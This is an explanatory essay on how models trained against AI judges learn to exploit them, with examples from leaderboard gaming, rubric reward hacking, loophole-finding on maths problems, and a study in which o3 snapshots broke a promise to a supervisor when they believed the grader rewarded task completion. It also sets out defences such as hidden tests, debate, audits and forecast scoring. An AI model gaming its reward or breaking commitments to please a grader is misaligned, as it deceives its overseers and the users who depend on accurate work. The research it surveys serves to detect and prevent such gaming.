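Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, let companies privately test several versions before releasing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

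### Votes by people with a stake in the result

*Should You Really Produce What Consumers Like Online?* (Hofstetter, Aryobsei and Herrmann, 2018) found that members of an open-innovation platform tended to vote for people who had voted for them. An idea's votes therefore partly reflected how many votes its author had given to others.

In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that just a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a chatbot's rank. Early votes may also influence later ones. When Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor added a single positive vote to randomly chosen comments on a news website, the comments' final ratings rose by 25% on average.

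Using the median score limits how much one rival can change a proposal's result. Suppose a proposal deserves scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 from five entrants, but one of them gives it a 2 instead of a 7. The mean falls from 7 to 6, while the median stays at 7. But the median also limits the influence of a single judge who sees the value of an unusual proposal, so novel proposals are less likely to win.

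### How training turns random errors into a bias

An AI judge tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of text, so training can consistently push the generator toward styles the judge overrates. This can happen even if the judge's errors look random across the generator's first proposals, with some styles overrated and others underrated. If the judge instead gave the same text a different score each time, its errors would mostly cancel out over many samples when training rewards the average proposal.

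Suppose a generator uses four styles equally often, and the ideas are equally good in all four. The judge's errors average zero, so a developer who tests the judge on these proposals finds no overall bias. If each round of training multiplies each style's share by e^error and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the shares change as follows:

| Style | Judge's error | Share at start | After one round | After three rounds |
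|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 25% | 51% | 81% |
| B | +0.5 | 25% | 31% | 18% |
| C | −0.5 | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| D | −1 | 25% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Average error | | 0 | +0.54 | +0.89 |

After three rounds, the average score has risen by 0.89 points without any change in quality.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with grade-school maths questions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote answers and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

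Zhou deliberately restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The effect depends on accuracy because

judge's pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × rate of false acceptance) − (share right × rate of false rejection)

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it came close to that limit when the model was often wrong.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
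|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, restricted reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B model, restricted reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

This is a problem for proposals because most new ideas fail. If 70% of a generator's proposals wouldn't work, a judge could overestimate the generator's success rate by up to 70 percentage points.

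Using the judge's scores as the reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points. With a different model, Gemma-3-12B, only three of five training runs inflated the judge's scores.

Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and choose the one it judged best. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, hardly more than the 27% for a single program, but the gap between the judge's approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 points to 59.

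### More criteria met, worse answers

A list of criteria narrows the decisions a judge has to make, but a generator can still exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a cheap, weak judge with a strong one on medical and scientific questions, and checked both against a panel of three leading models.

Under the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one. In about a third of cases, it gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, it inferred something that wasn't in the answer, and in most of the rest it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge's mistakes were of the same kinds, in similar proportions.

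Training with a judge that applies the criteria correctly can still make answers worse if the criteria leave something out. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's for 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

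A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for what they included, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Answers grew longer during training and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test other weights, so this explanation is uncertain. For proposals, criteria that reward mentioning risks, baselines and ethical safeguards could similarly produce long plans that mention all of these without handling any of them well.

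### Which weakness a model exploits first

A generator can exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes writes text that triggers the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines exposure as how often the model produces a certain kind of empty answer multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, with both rates measured before training.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 4% of them are one kind of empty answer, and the judge accepts that kind 30% of the time, the model earns about three rewards per step from it. If only 0.3% are another kind, and the judge accepts that kind 90% of the time, the model earns about 0.7. The model is therefore likely to learn to exploit the less serious flaw in the judge first, because it earns rewards from that flaw about four times as often.

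The researchers trained a small model on maths problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges in 36 runs. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, whereas the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The model usually began exploiting the judge after collecting several hundred rewards for empty answers.

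A judge that was accurate on ordinary answers could still be exploited in training. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers from the model being trained, but it accepted two kinds of empty answer more than 60% of the time. The model exploited this judge in all three runs on hard problems. The judge's base model had a lower balanced accuracy, 0.933, but was exploited in only one of three runs.

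Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A rewarded answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is the only one rewarded in a group of eight, but +0.58 if six are rewarded. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore has more influence on training where good answers are rare. A developer who wants proposals for very difficult problems should include such problems when testing the judge.

These results come from one small model, and Lyu and colleagues had to teach it the empty answers first. Before that, only 19 of about 175,000 responses matched any of the 14 kinds. Larger models may also find flaws that nobody has listed. But the same two factors appear in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which added known biases to a judge and analysed how easily a model could discover and exploit each one.

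### Models that follow the grader

The models in these experiments don't need to know anything about their judge, because training can reinforce an empty answer without that knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act on what they believe a grader, an automatic judge of their outputs, will score highly. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training.

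The researchers gave two copies of each snapshot opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would help them finish a programming task.

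| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed the results much less.

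The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and mixed on the other two. The study covers only one training run, and the models may have recalled the invented documents better in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, and none accounted for the trend.

Unlike an ordinary generator, a model that acts on beliefs about its grader could respond as soon as it learns the rule, much as a contest entrant does. It might exploit a flaw in the rule on its first attempt.

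### Hidden tests and limited feedback

A test not used in training can reveal gaming that doesn't show up in the reward. The model trained with the weak medical judge peaked on an independent benchmark at step 200. By step 450, it had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark, although the judge's scores were still rising.

For proposals, the hidden test could be an expert review of a small sample, which would mainly take up the experts' time. The developer can't use it too often, because choosing the best of 200 training runs by their results on the hidden test would make it work like another public leaderboard.

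Developers can get a warning with less work by using the generator itself. They show it the criteria, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. In the rubric experiments, this probability stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked. It is useful for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

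Less detailed scores make it harder to exploit a judge's small errors. If a judge's scores are accurate only to about half a point, a developer can round 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 to 7, so that the differences don't affect training. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a similar rule for leaderboards in 2015, under which a team's public score changes only after a clear improvement. But small, real improvements also go unrewarded, and rounding doesn't help against large errors.

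### Changing and mixing judges

Adding judges is a poor defence if they share a weakness. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer. Training against only one of them still raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three, from 44% to 55%. When Zhou used the three judges' agreement as the reward, the share rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often (85% of the time instead of 56%).

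Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. When the judge had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to check the work. Training on a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer also prevented the inflation. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In the programming test, this procedure made a very small judge worse.

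A judge of proposals could write down the result it expects from the experiment before reading the author's prediction, then explain any disagreement. Zhou leaves extending the method to open-ended work for future research, so nobody knows how much protection this would give.

Developers can also vary the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria at each training step, scoring all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best, and rewards on the training topics stayed close to those of ordinary training. This makes a trick less reliable, but every criterion still counts some of the time, and any criteria missing from the original list are still missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach that repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

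Changing the rules makes it less clear what a good proposal needs. Human entrants would object if a sponsor kept changing the criteria, and a generator gets a noisier signal. Updated judges also cost money. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers had difficulty judging answers from newer, stronger models, and that all of them did somewhat worse on unfamiliar questions.

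Blocking known flaws one at a time gives little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of empty answer the model had exploited first. The model exploited another kind instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Opponents can find flaws that a judge would miss. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained to argue without an opponent became more repetitive and learned arguments that convinced their own judge but not other models. Models trained in debates used more evidence. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports less gaming when two AI systems argue before a judge. Debate requires at least one more model to write arguments, and it gives the judge more to read. It may also reduce novelty, because an unfamiliar idea is often easier to attack than to defend.

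### Penalties for claims that fail an audit

A sponsor can check some of a proposal's factual claims and deduct points for false ones. Suppose a false claim adds 1 point to the score, and auditors check one proposal in ten and catch every false claim in those they check. The penalty must then exceed 10 points for the claim to lower the proposal's expected score. More frequent audits would allow a smaller penalty but cost more.

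Large penalties also discourage ambitious, honest proposals if auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly reject 2% of true claims, a proposal with ten true claims has an 18% chance of failing an audit, while one with two has a 4% chance. A generator would therefore learn to make fewer claims, and might leave out the most novel part of the plan.

In group-relative training, a large penalty on one proposal can raise the advantages of the others in its group. If four proposals score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the last loses 10 points for a false claim, the advantages become +0.40, +0.66, +0.66 and −1.72, so training reinforces even the proposal that scored 6. Removing the penalized proposal from the group would keep the other comparisons fair, but it would also remove the penalty.

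There is little direct evidence on how well such penalties work, but the rubric experiments suggest they are needed, since false claims increased when the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. Claims are easier to check when they must come from known sources. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models trained to change a listener's beliefs using only a given set of evidence, so that a judge can more reliably identify invented evidence. A sponsor could similarly require proposals to cite only papers in a shared library, but this would exclude ideas that depend on other work. Audits also can't expose plans that cite everything correctly but won't work. To find those, the sponsor would have to run some of the top-rated proposals.

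### Scoring the proposal's own forecasts

A sponsor can require each proposal to give the probability that its experiment will reach a stated result. After the experiment, the forecast receives a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment reaches the result and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Claiming 90% raises it to 0.57. The difference, 0.36, is the square of the 0.6 exaggeration, so an honest forecast always has the lowest expected penalty.

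This penalty favors safe experiments, because even an honest forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, while one of 95% has a penalty of less than 0.05. A sponsor could instead have the judge make its own forecast first and reward the proposal for improving on it:

bonus = (judge's probability − outcome)² − (stated probability − outcome)²

If the judge gives an idea a 20% chance and the author correctly gives it 60%, the expected bonus is 0.16. Uncertainty alone no longer lowers the reward. But an author who knows that a popular idea will fail can also earn a large bonus by proposing it and forecasting failure. The bonus should therefore be a small addition to a reward for the value of the result.

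Evidence for this defence is indirect. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a small model that learned from benchmark results and remained accurate when researchers paraphrased the ideas and tested for bias towards longer ones. This suggests that judges trained on outcomes may be harder to influence with style. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning alone, the model gamed the reward and gave incomplete reasoning, so they had to train it on worked examples first.

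Forecasts also cost money to score because someone has to run the experiments. A sponsor that carries out one proposal in 20 can score only 5% of the forecasts. If it chooses those proposals by their claimed probability of success, authors will again have a reason to exaggerate. Choosing some at random would reduce that incentive, but the sponsor would have to pay for experiments it expects to fail.
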